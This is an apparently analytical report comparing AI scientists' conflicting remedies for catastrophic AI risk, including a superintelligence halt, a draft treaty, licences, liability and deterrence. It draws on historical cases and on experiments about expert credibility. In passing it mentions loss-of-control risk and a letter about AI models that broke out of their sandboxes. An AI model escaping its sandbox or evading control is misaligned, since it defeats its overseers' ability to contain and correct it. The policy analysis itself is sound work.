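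| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting dictatorship or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | low | low | low | medium |
| US national project | high | low | high | high |
| Light regulation | high | high | medium | medium |
| Threat of sabotage | medium | low | high | medium |

These ratings are the opinions of two researchers at Soares's institute, and they favour the halt, but the last column gives no reason to prefer a halt to light regulation. The table should persuade someone who mainly fears rogue AI, but it should be less persuasive to Bengio, who now worries more about an AI-backed dictatorship.

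Six months later, the same two researchers helped write the treaty proposal, in which they argue that the world's present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule than their treaty does. If a company succeeded in aligning a superintelligence, they write, perhaps one to ten people would control it. Their argument about the present course fits the table only if today's light regulation doesn't last. They do expect governments to get more involved, and they name a US national project, which they rate as high risk, as one of the more likely changes.

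### One training run under every proposal

The proposals are easier to compare when applied to the same case. Suppose a company wants to train a new general-purpose agent using 5 × 10^26 FLOP and then sell it. Nobody expects the agent to be superintelligent, but nobody can rule it out.

| Proposal | Would it allow the training run? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger's moratorium | forbids it | this is frontier development |
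| Draft treaty | forbids it | the run is 500 times over the limit of 10^24 FLOP |
| Hendrycks's pause | probably forbids it | the run would be among the largest |
| Superintelligence statement | ignores it | it covers only superintelligence |
| Aguirre's caps | permits it on conditions | the run uses half the training allowance and must last at least 58 days; the company faces extra liability |
| Beijing red lines | permits it on conditions | the company must register the run, and the model must not cross a line |
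| Bengio's licence | permits it on conditions | independent experts must first judge it safe to train |
| Russell's risk limit | permits it on conditions | the calculated risk must be low enough, but nobody can yet calculate it |
| Hinton's safety approval | ignores it | the company needs approval only before it sells the model |
| Liability | permits it on conditions | the company must pay for harm |
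| Cybersecurity letter | permits it on conditions | a model that can hack needs a much stronger sandbox |
| Scientist AI | ignores it | it is a research programme, though its guardrail could later check the agent |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | ignores it | the signers ask only for tools to slow down |
| Amodei's proposed law | permits it on conditions | the company must assess the risks and accept outside testing, and the government may block the run |
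| Perplexity limit | permits it on conditions | the model must not predict text better than the agreed limit allows |
| Deterrence | permits it on conditions | rivals must not see the run as a bid for dominance |

Only Krueger's moratorium and the draft treaty clearly forbid the run, though Hendrycks's pause probably would too. Most of the other remedies would allow it on certain conditions. These range from one that companies could meet immediately to Russell's, which would stop the run until someone invents a way to calculate the risk.

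The table also shows that Bengio's two requests are compatible for this run. He signed the call to prohibit superintelligence and has asked for licences, but the prohibition would not cover this run, so a minister who followed both requests would send the company to the licensing experts. Krueger and Amodei contradict each other, because Krueger would forbid the run whatever the evidence and Amodei would allow it with the right safeguards.

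Suppose better algorithms let the company build an equally capable agent with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft treaty would now permit the run if inspectors approved it and the new algorithms were on the list of approved techniques. Bengio's experts would have the same worries as before. Now suppose the company uses the original amount of compute but builds a system with no goals. Bengio's experts should be much less worried, but the run would still be 500 times over the treaty's limit. The main weakness of a compute limit is that it ignores what kind of system is being built, which is also why inspectors can apply it easily.

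### Remedies that work together

Many of the conditions in the table could apply to the same model. A company could get a licence to train it, keep it in a strong sandbox, have outsiders test it against red lines, add a guardrail before release and buy insurance against the harm it might do. Bengio has asked for most of these measures, each of which covers a different stage or a different kind of failure.

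A ban can also be combined with licences if it covers only the most dangerous systems. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for two decades and license less powerful AI according to its training compute. Aguirre likewise combines his caps with liability for systems below them.

Barnett and colleagues looked for common ground between five plans: Miotti's, Aguirre's, Hendrycks's 2025 deterrence strategy, and two of their own (an emergency halt and a moratorium on making AI chips). All five need substantial control over computing power, by tracking chips, monitoring data centres or restricting chip factories. Most also need companies to protect their models from theft and limit the release of freely downloadable ones. This is the researchers' own reading of other people's plans, but it suggests that a government could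 start work before choosing between a halt, licences and deterrence. It could track chip shipments with existing technology, though chips that reliably report their own location or use are much further off.

### Remedies that can follow one another

Some remedies conflict only if governments adopt them at the same time. The draft treaty has a staged version that begins with transparency, and the tools company scientists want for slowing down could later help enforce a halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers how a stand-off based on sabotage could turn into a verified agreement, for example if countries promised not to attack each other and shared AI's benefits. A halt could give researchers time to develop designs like Bengio's, and governments could then license the ones that worked.

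The order of the remedies matters because some make later ones harder. Amodei's slowdown would let companies keep training better models, and each of these could make a later halt more intrusive. Under Krueger's plan, governments would dismantle the chip factories, so they could not quickly go back to licensing large models if a safe design turned up. The treaty's drafters estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. They see this as an advantage because it would give others time to intervene, but they aren't convinced that it is worth losing the AI people already use.

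### Remedies that conflict

Krueger's moratorium and the draft treaty both forbid a training run that Amodei's law could allow, so a country could not combine Amodei's approach with either one. They also conflict with each other, because Krueger would eliminate the advanced chips that the treaty lets people keep using. Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than the treaty's. Negotiators could settle on a number in between, but the treaty's drafters would say that a cap at today's level comes too late, and Amodei would say that one far below it gives up models that researchers need.

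Deterrence also conflicts with good security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that the threat of sabotage deters rivals only if companies' security is strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere. A licensing regulator would want security that kept everyone out. Preserving the democracies' lead over China, as Amodei wants, also calls for tight security, because a country trying to stay ahead has little reason to leave its data centres open to Chinese sabotage.

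### Would the treaty stop Bengio's own research?

The draft treaty's definition of a training run has no exception for systems without goals. It would affect the parts of Bengio's Scientist AI programme differently:

- LawZero could train small test models below 10^22 FLOP without asking anyone.
- It could adapt an existing model into a guardrail with up to 10^23 FLOP, but above 10^22 it would need approval and could use only listed techniques.
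- It could train a new Scientist AI with up to 10^24 FLOP if the treaty's technical body put its new methods on the list, and if American and Chinese inspectors agreed.
- It could not train a larger one without a special exemption.
- It could not use any version to help build superintelligence while the treaty was in force.

The size limit matters because LawZero wants to go far beyond small experiments. In July 2026 it said it would use computing power donated by Nvidia to train and test core parts of Scientist AI "at scale". Bengio and colleagues eventually want to train a full version from scratch instead of adapting a model that learned by imitating people. They argue that more computing power would make Scientist AI safer and more accurate, since it would get closer to the one correct answer to each question. The treaty limits computing power because its drafters expect more of it to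 make AI more dangerous. If each group is right about its own kind of system, the treaty would hold back the one design that becomes safer with more computing power.

The ban on research could restrict Bengio's work even on small models. It covers new training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, and Bengio hopes his method will do that. The technical body could classify the work as "controlled", which would let it continue under supervision, or as "prohibited", which would end it.

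An exemption is possible. The draft names safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology as examples, and the head of the technical body could add other work judged safe. But the United States and China could each veto the decision. Canada and Germany, which are paying for much of LawZero's research, would have no vote unless they joined the executive council.

So the treaty would forbid Bengio's programme at full scale unless both superpowers agreed to an exception. Its drafters have good reason to want one, since they would lift the treaty only after years of successful alignment research. They could exempt designs like Bengio's, but somebody would still have to decide, before anyone had built a large Scientist AI, whether it was safe to train one. The licence Bengio himself proposes would require the same decision.

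## What do theory and earlier cases say about scientists who agree on a danger but not on a cure?

No government could adopt everything these scientists ask for, because some of their remedies conflict. Political scientists and sociologists have studied similar disputes for decades. Some of their theories imply that experts lose influence when they can't agree on a policy. Others imply that people who support the same rule can disagree about nearly everything else without much harm.

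### Experts who speak with one voice

Haas (1992) gave the standard definition of an epistemic community in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on experts and international policy. It is a network of experts who share four things: values, beliefs about what causes a problem and which policies would help, standards for judging evidence, and a "common policy enterprise". The last means that they apply their knowledge to the same set of problems, presumably because they think doing so will make people better off.

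These experts gain influence when politicians face something they don't understand, often after a shock. Ministers may not know what is in their country's interest because they can't tell what will happen if they do nothing. The experts explain what would happen and rule out some options. If their colleagues abroad give the same advice, governments find it easier to agree with each other. That last step fails if officials in Washington listen to Amodei while officials in Ottawa listen to Krueger.

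The AI scientists fit only part of Haas's definition. They all want to prevent a catastrophe, and one could call their warnings a common enterprise. But they disagree about which policies would work, and even about how long safety research will take, and they have no agreed way to find out who is right. By his definition, they look more like several small communities that share a fear.

Haas leaves open the possibility that such a group could have influence. He expects even a true epistemic community to argue, sometimes intensely, before it reaches a new consensus. He also mentions talks on international commodity agreements that collapsed because new knowledge had convinced people that cooperation would bring no joint gains. Consensus among experts therefore doesn't always lead governments to cooperate.

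Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, hypothesises that the more cohesive a community is, the more likely it is to influence policy. When recognised experts give the same advice, people tend to see it as the considered view of those best placed to know. Cross thinks personal ties and professional training matter even more than shared knowledge, because people who trust each other can settle their differences before they speak in public. The AI scientists have some of these ties. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang have been meeting since 2023 and have produced joint red lines despite the rivalry between their countries.

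Cross also lists conditions that earlier studies linked to experts' influence: access to top decision makers, respected quantitative data, requests that fit existing norms, and a focus on shaping the first debate about a problem rather than the final decision. Agreement on the danger might therefore be enough to get governments talking about AI catastrophe, and the dispute over remedies might reduce the scientists' influence only once officials have to write a law.

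Adler (1992), in the same journal issue as Haas's article, gives evidence that experts can influence policy without being fully united. *The emergence of cooperation* is a study of the American arms control experts who, as Cross recounts, helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Adler found that they were several factions with enough common ground to take on their rivals together. But these factions agreed that the superpowers should limit their weapons by negotiation, which is more than Krueger and Amodei agree on.

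### What makes a norm spread

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, American political scientists, described in 1998 how new international norms succeed. Campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, begin by persuading a few governments. A norm rarely spreads quickly until about a third of all states have adopted it. Others then follow because they want to belong and to look respectable. Eventually people take the norm for granted, as with women's right to vote, which hardly anyone now debates.

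Women's suffrage took a long time to reach that tipping point. Twenty countries had adopted it by 1930, more than 80 years after American campaigners met at Seneca Falls, and about 48 more followed in the next two decades. Three or four overlapping international campaigns pushed for it. They could succeed without always coordinating because they all wanted votes for women.

Finnemore and Sikkink's model seems to require norm entrepreneurs to agree on the standard of behaviour itself, though they do not list what must be agreed. Campaigners can differ over reasons and tactics, but if they promote different standards, their norms compete, and a government that accepts one may feel it has done enough. Krueger argues that nobody should develop frontier AI, while Amodei argues that companies should develop it slowly and with safeguards. A vaguer text that both men could sign might not solve the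 problem, because Finnemore and Sikkink also cite research suggesting that clear and specific norms spread more easily.

The content of a norm may matter more than the unity of its supporters. Many of the people who campaigned for women's suffrage also ran a powerful international campaign against alcohol, which never reached a tipping point. Norms that protect innocent people from bodily harm tend to do well, especially if the link between cause and harm is short. Campaigners against landmines could show photographs of people who had lost their legs. The AI scientists warn of much greater harm, but the chain of events leading to it is long and hard to picture.

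A norm's success also depends on which states adopt it. More than 120 countries signed the ban on landmines in 1997 even though the United States refused. A norm against superintelligence could not succeed without the United States, because the companies most likely to build it are American. The scientists would need the United States to adopt the norm even if they agreed on every detail.

### Quarrels inside a movement

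Robert Benford, an American sociologist, studied disputes among groups that campaigned against nuclear weapons in Austin, Texas, in the 1980s. In a 1993 article, he sorted them into disputes over what the problem was, how to solve it, and how to present the cause to the public. *The Role of Ideas*, a university textbook chapter, describes a dispute of the first kind, in which some groups wanted to talk about underlying causes of the arms race, such as the power of the weapons industry, while others preferred to blame particular politicians and policies.

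Benford found that the quarrels used up time and energy and helped break up some groups, but also drew the members of other groups closer together and encouraged a division of labour, with different groups appealing to different people. His study therefore doesn't show whether movements in general should hide their disputes. It also covers local activists, who had far less access to governments than Hinton or Bengio has.

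The American movement against the death penalty is a clearer case of a useful division of labour. *The Role of Ideas* notes that some opponents go to court to stop individual executions, while others campaign to abolish the penalty. Saving one client does not hinder abolition. Bengio's licences and the prohibition he signed are compatible in the same way, but Amodei's plan and Krueger's are not.

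When the danger is extreme, disputes over remedies can also discourage people from acting. According to *The Role of Ideas*, messages about a crisis get people's attention but can leave them helpless, so campaigners also have to convince them that something can be done. If one scientist tells a minister that only a halt will prevent extinction, and another says that a halt is infeasible, the minister may believe both and give up.

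Campaigners can sometimes avoid a dispute by asking for less. The organisers of a nuclear freeze referendum in California first wanted to stop the development of nuclear weapons and spend the money saved on human needs. Polls showed that they would lose, so they dropped the spending demand. People who disagreed about public spending could then vote for the same freeze, and the referendum passed.

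### One rule, many reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) how judges and others in legal disputes can decide a case together when they disagree about fundamental principles. They agree on the result and on a narrow reason for it. If they get stuck on an abstract question, they move to a more specific one.

The cybersecurity letter of October 2026 is an agreement of this kind, because its signers can all want stronger sandboxes without agreeing on why the AI models broke out.

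In the superintelligence statement, by contrast, the signers agreed on a broad aim and left the particulars for later, much as people who all believe in free speech may disagree about whether it protects flag burning. Broad agreements like this help build a coalition, but they don't give officials a rule to apply. Campaigners can put off the hard questions for years, whereas judges are pushed towards particulars because they have to decide the case before them.

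Sunstein's theory suggests that the AI scientists should do best when they ask for specific steps they can all support without agreeing on how AI might kill everyone. Such steps may be too small, though. Better sandboxes could prevent some break-ins, but Krueger and Yudkowsky do not think they would contain a superintelligence.

### The atomic scientists, 1945–1950

In June 1945 a committee at the University of Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, warned the US government that other countries would soon learn to make atomic bombs. The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed to prevent one. The committee wanted the government to show the bomb to the world first, in a desert or on a barren island.

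Five days later four of the project's most senior physicists, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, gave the opposite advice. As the scientific panel of the committee advising on the bomb, they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also reported that their colleagues were not unanimous.

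In July Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, drafted a petition to President Truman. He and 69 others asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The same month Compton had a colleague poll 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory.

| What the United States should do with the bomb | Share of the 150 scientists |
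|---|---|
| use it in the most effective military way | 15% |
| give a military demonstration in Japan, then offer another chance to surrender | 46% |
| give a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, then offer a chance to surrender | 26% |
| demonstrate it publicly but not use it in the war | 11% |
| keep it as secret as possible and not use it in the war | 2% |

Nobody had defined a "military demonstration", which could mean an attack on a remote naval base or on a city. Compton told the army that the most popular answer matched his own preference, though some who chose it were probably trying to prevent what happened at Hiroshima. An official could similarly cite the signatures on the superintelligence statement to support a policy that many of the signers never wanted.

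The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. The scientists' disagreement made it easier to ignore the Franck Report, but it probably did not change the outcome. On 1 June, before Franck's group finished writing, the government's committee had recommended using the bomb without warning, and Szilard's petition never reached Truman. The scientists could not appeal to voters either. The sociologist Meyer points out that most people did not know nuclear weapons were possible until the United States dropped them.

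They did better at home after the war. In October 1945 Oppenheimer and Fermi endorsed a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in running atomic energy. Many younger scientists thought this was dangerous and went to Washington to lobby against it. Congress abandoned the bill and in 1946 put a civilian commission in charge. The younger scientists won even though more famous colleagues had taken the other side, but the new law also imposed severe secrecy, which they had not wanted.

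Scientists came closest to agreeing on a remedy that same year. Many welcomed the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, including Edward Teller, who later became the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb. The plan, which owed much to Oppenheimer, would have created an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Any mine outside the authority would break the rules, so nobody would have to guess whether a country was mining uranium for power stations or bombs. The draft AI treaty's limits on training compute similarly replace a difficult judgment with a simple rule.

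The plan failed anyway. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American version to the United Nations, added punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and was already working on a bomb of its own. Baruch's changes made agreement harder, but many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted the original plan. In Haas's terms, the balance of power between states limited what even united experts could achieve.

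The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and American scientists then split over whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful. In October the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers met under Oppenheimer, and all eight who were present opposed a crash programme. Six said the United States should never build the weapon. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to build it. Teller and Lawrence lobbied hard for the bomb, and in January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue.

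Teller gave politicians who wanted the bomb a respected scientist to quote. But the military chiefs and powerful members of Congress wanted it too, and by several accounts Truman's main question was whether the Russians could build one. The small disagreement between Oppenheimer's group of six and Fermi and Rabi seems not to have affected the result.

Teller and Oppenheimer disagreed about the danger as well as the remedy. Oppenheimer feared the hydrogen bomb, while Teller was more afraid that the Soviet Union would get it first. Amodei has both fears about AI, which helps explain why he supports a slowdown but insists that authoritarian states must not take the lead.

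### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist warned that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

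In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses. Researchers could carry on with most other work. Berg's group also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines, and proposed an international conference for early the next year. As far as anyone knows, scientists put off the experiments as requested.

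About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and disagreed a good deal about what should come next. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and signed Berg's letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without new rules. A group of left-wing scientists wanted the public to have more say and thought the researchers should not regulate themselves. Others argued about how dangerous each type of experiment was.

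Most participants finally agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments would need only ordinary laboratory care, while riskier ones would need sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Some experiments should not go ahead yet, they agreed. The NIH issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976. It could enforce them by withdrawing funding, because it paid for much of the research.

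Of the three cases, this one best supports the view that scientists should unite behind a narrow request. Watson and Berg both supported the same short moratorium, even though they later wanted different rules. The organisers of Asilomar also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, two subjects that could have split the meeting.

But the pause letter of 2023 also made a short-term request, and no leading AI company stopped. The main difference is probably that Berg and his colleagues themselves wanted to do the experiments they were asking people to postpone. Few companies had money at stake in 1974, and Genentech, the first big firm to use the new method, was founded only in 1976. Like Berg, the company scientists who signed *Pacing the Frontier* do the dangerous work themselves, but they can't stop it without their employers' consent.

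States were not openly racing to develop the technique either, but the Soviet Union had secretly begun a large biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. The scientists' narrow request worked for university laboratories, but their rules did nothing to stop this programme, the most dangerous user of the technique.

### Climate scientists

Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet and that greenhouse gas emissions have to fall, but they have argued openly for years about how to cut them.

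James Hansen warned the US Congress about global warming in 1988. In 2013 he and three other climate scientists published a letter urging environmentalists to support nuclear power, arguing that wind and solar power could not grow fast enough alone. Mark Jacobson, an engineer at Stanford, thought the United States could run entirely on wind, water and sunlight. After 21 researchers published a detailed criticism of his calculations in 2017, he sued the lead author and the journal's publisher for $10 million, but later dropped the case.

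Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, divides them more deeply. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, called for research into spraying sulphur into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. In 2022 more than 60 scholars asked governments to agree never to use such methods and to stop funding their development. The next year a similar number, including Hansen, signed a letter in favour of research.

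Governments have acted, though weakly, on the danger scientists agree on. They signed a framework treaty in 1992, set binding emissions targets for rich countries in 1997, and agreed in Paris in 2015 that each country would set its own target. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have still risen by more than 60 percent since 1990.

The scientists' disagreement over nuclear power does not seem to have caused this failure. Companies that sold or burned fossil fuels paid for a long campaign to cast doubt on the warming itself, which the scientists agreed on. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would harm the American economy or set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones such as China. The senators were worried about cost and competition, and agreement among scientists about nuclear power would not have changed that.

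The Paris agreement also shows how countries can cooperate despite disagreeing about methods. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, but both can measure their emissions cuts in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Russell's proposed risk limit would work similarly, since each developer could choose how to meet it. But nobody can yet calculate the risk from an AI system, whereas officials can estimate a country's emissions fairly well.

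Geoengineering has no such common measure, because a government can't both spray sulphur and agree never to spray it. Countries failed to agree even on a joint study of the subject at UN meetings in 2019 and 2024. The scientists' dispute may have contributed, though governments also disagreed about who should control the research and who would bear the risks.

Climate scientists have another advantage over the AI scientists. The UN's climate panel has assessed the evidence since 1990 and avoids telling governments which policies to choose, so someone can reject Hansen's view of nuclear power and still accept the panel's findings. The *International AI Safety Report* also avoids recommending policies, but it is only a few years old, and Bengio, who chairs it, campaigns prominently for particular remedies.

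### What three cases can settle

The atomic case contains several separate decisions, so the three cases provide six episodes to compare.

| Episode | Did the scientists agree on a remedy? | Rivalry between states | Opposing interests at home | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the bomb, 1945 | no | a world war | strong | used it |
| Civilian control, 1945–46 | no, and some leaders backed the rival bill | weak | fairly strong | adopted much of what the younger scientists wanted |
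| International control, 1946 | largely | very strong | fairly strong | failed to agree |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | no | very strong | strong | built it |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | largely, on a narrow request | weak | weak | adopted guidelines |
| Climate, since 1990 | on cutting emissions, but not on how | strong | very strong | signed treaties, but emissions rose |

The third row shows that agreement on a remedy is not enough, and the second suggests that scientists can sometimes succeed without it. Both successes came where rivalry between states was weak. AI scientists face something closer to the state rivalry that atomic scientists faced, combined with the industrial opposition that climate scientists met. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that unity alone would get them a treaty.

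The cases of 1946 and 1950 do not prove that unity is useless either, because rivalry was so strong in both that it could have hidden a smaller effect of the scientists' agreement or disagreement. Measuring that effect would require comparing two countries or periods with the same rivalry and the same industry, one with united scientists and one with divided scientists. Haas recommends roughly this kind of comparison, between countries where an expert community was active and countries where it was not, but none of these cases offers one.

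The remedy itself may also affect whether scientists agree. Biologists could agree on a moratorium in 1974 partly because it was short and required them to give up little. If scientists agree more easily on remedies that governments would accept anyway, agreement and success will go together even when agreement does not cause success.

The ozone layer shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of agreement among scientists. Atmospheric scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production. Haas treats this as a success for an epistemic community, and notes that scientists at one producer stuck to their findings against the company's immediate economic needs. But the deal may also have been easier because there were few large producers and the biggest expected to sell substitutes. We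 can't observe what would have happened with the same companies and a divided group of scientists. In an experiment, researchers can show people the same warning with and without a dispute over what to do, but they can't reproduce the pressures on a government.

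## How do audiences react when experts disagree or advocate a policy?

Most experiments on scientists' credibility come from climate science and medicine, and most participants are Americans reading a short text online. Many experiments test what happens when a single scientist advocates a policy, and many others test disputes between experts about facts, but very few test disputes about remedies.

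### One scientist, different requests

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University had more than 1,200 American adults read the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post. The versions differed in their level of advocacy, as one of the team recounts in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*.

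Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that Wilson kept his credibility when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or made one specific recommendation. He lost some credibility only when he called for new nuclear power plants. ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* adds that the other five versions did not harm his colleagues' credibility either.

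Nobody in this experiment disagreed with Wilson about facts or remedies. The nuclear result may mean that people distrust a scientist who backs any contested remedy, or just that opponents of nuclear power think less of someone who supports it.

Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), an overlapping team, tested more policy proposals in *Controversy matters*. They had 2,453 American adults read an opinion article by Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. The warning was the same in every version on a given topic. Some versions ended there, while in others Wilson also proposed either a mild policy, such as signs about hand washing, or a contested one, such as compulsory yearly flu shots for all Americans.

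The table shows how much each proposal changed Wilson's credibility, on a scale from 1 to 8, compared with the warning alone. An asterisk marks a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Danger | Mild proposal | Contested proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.29* | +0.01 |

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to holding the diagnosis fixed and varying the remedy, though it has only one scientist. A contested proposal hurt Wilson on one topic and helped him on another. The loss over flu shots was about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average). So a scientist who asks for a ban on superintelligence won't necessarily lose credibility, but could if people feel about the ban as they do about compulsory flu shots.

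Beall and colleagues found that readers' reactions depended largely on what they thought Wilson wanted, especially whether he meant to serve the public. They also describe an earlier experiment in which a purely informative message raised trust among people who had learned to expect information from climate scientists and lowered it among those who had learned to expect persuasion. A persuasive message had the opposite effects. Bengio's audience gets informative messages from the report he chairs and persuasive ones from his campaigning.

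### Protesters, partisans and other countries

Scientists' actions for a cause may damage their credibility more than the policies they ask for. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, showed 636 Americans two profiles of environmental scientists. One taught and did research, while police had arrested the other for trying to block a railway. Readers rated the arrested scientist's expertise 0.63 standard deviations lower and their trust in that scientist's whole field 0.25 lower. In an experiment on milder activism, 491 people rated the competence of a scientist who went to rallies only 0.15 lower than that of one who gave public lectures, and they agreed with both about equally.

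*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) found no such loss of trust. Each of its 2,856 American participants read one news report about a climate protest. Trust in environmental scientists was about the same whether a scientist joined the protest, endorsed it or didn't appear in the report. Support for more offshore drilling, which the protesters opposed, did not change either.

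The two results may differ because Thürmer and colleagues' readers could compare the arrested scientist with a law-abiding one, while Dablander and colleagues' readers could not. Newspaper readers can make the same kind of comparison when an article quotes Krueger alongside Amodei. But neither team presented scientists as disagreeing about anything.

Taking a side in an election seems riskier than backing a policy. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president in 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports an experiment in which a reminder of the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in the journal and in scientists generally. But when participants read a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97 percent of climate scientists agree people are changing the climate, the reminder had only a small and statistically insignificant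 effect on whether they believed in human-caused climate change. People can apparently trust a source less without changing their minds about the danger.

Most of the evidence from outside the United States comes from surveys. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* reports, based on 71,922 responses, that most people in most countries want scientists to engage more in policymaking. Thürmer and colleagues cite a global figure of 54 percent in favour of scientists' advocacy and 20 percent against. They also cite Danish focus groups whose members mostly wanted scientists to stay neutral, and an American survey in which 67 percent of Democrats but 35 percent of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates. Dablander and colleagues mention research across several countries in which activism raised scientists' credibility in some and damaged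 it in none.

### When experts contradict each other

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, collected 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. They sorted the uncertainty in each message into four kinds:

- a known gap in knowledge
- a numerical range or probability
- disagreement among experts or in the evidence
- the general possibility that later research will change the picture.

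Disagreement among experts was the only kind of uncertainty that did harm fairly consistently. It never raised people's belief in a message, their trust in its source or their willingness to follow its advice, and it often lowered at least one of these or made scientists seem less certain. Numerical ranges never did harm overall. By this evidence, giving his estimate as a range does Hinton little harm, but he may be hurt when LeCun appears beside him and dismisses it.

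Audiences usually react only slightly worse when experts disagree. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled 43 articles and found that disagreement worsened people's attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who hadn't read about a disagreement would have a more favourable attitude than one who had about 53 times in 100. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found no overall effect on trust in the source across 28 studies, but it combined all kinds of uncertainty, not just disagreement.

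The effect of disagreement also depends on the topic. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, tested all four kinds of uncertainty on a national sample of 2,247 Americans. Disagreement did some harm on climate change, but none on dangerous machinery or the labeling of genetically modified food.

Most of the experiments in the 2020 review concern facts, such as whether a vaccine is safe. At least two are closer to disputes about remedies. In one, with 598 Americans, news of controversy lowered support for requiring girls to have the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical cancer. In the other, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) told people that 60, 80 or 98 percent of experts agreed about an environmental policy. More agreement raised support for the policy among people who trusted scientists, but lowered it among people who didn't.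 Gustafson and Rice suspect that near-unanimity looked like collusion to the second group. If so, visible disagreement might help the AI scientists, at least with people inclined to think they are colluding.

Gustafson and Rice offer several reasons why disagreement does harm, and two of them lead to different predictions for the AI scientists. One is that people average the experts' opinions. If Krueger and Amodei both say AI could be catastrophic, averaging their views weakens the case for each remedy but not the warning. The other is that people dislike conflict between experts, which could make them trust both men less and perhaps take the danger less seriously.

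People also need some explanation for why experts disagree. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues studied this in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (2017), whose subtitle gives the main options as "Bias and incompetence or a complex and random world?" Bias is an easy explanation for the dispute over AI, because Amodei runs a company that would lose its business under a halt. But experts can also disagree about remedies in good faith, because nobody knows what governments will agree to. The scientists could help themselves by saying so, since an audience left to guess may well assume bias.

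### Does a radical group help the moderates?

Some campaigners hope that an extreme group will make a moderate one look reasonable, while others fear that it will discredit everyone. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group, then about a second, moderate one, which was described the same way to everyone.

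The experiments are useful here because the researchers varied the first group's aims and its tactics separately. In the climate experiment, the group wanted to end the use of fossil fuels either over 15 years or within one year. It either held peaceful marches or damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars. The first and second groups shared a cause and differed over the remedy, with no dispute about facts.

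The table shows the change in support for the moderate group, in standard deviations, worked out from the averages the researchers published.

| Change in the first group | Animal rights experiment | Climate experiment |
|---|---|---|
| radical tactics instead of peaceful ones | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| radical aims instead of moderate ones | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| radical aims instead of moderate ones, with peaceful tactics throughout | +0.13 | +0.06 |

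Only the first row differs clearly from zero. Radical tactics helped the moderates a little, while radical aims made no measurable difference to their support. (In the animal rights experiment, people did identify slightly more with the moderates when the first group had radical aims, but this did not happen again in the climate experiment.)

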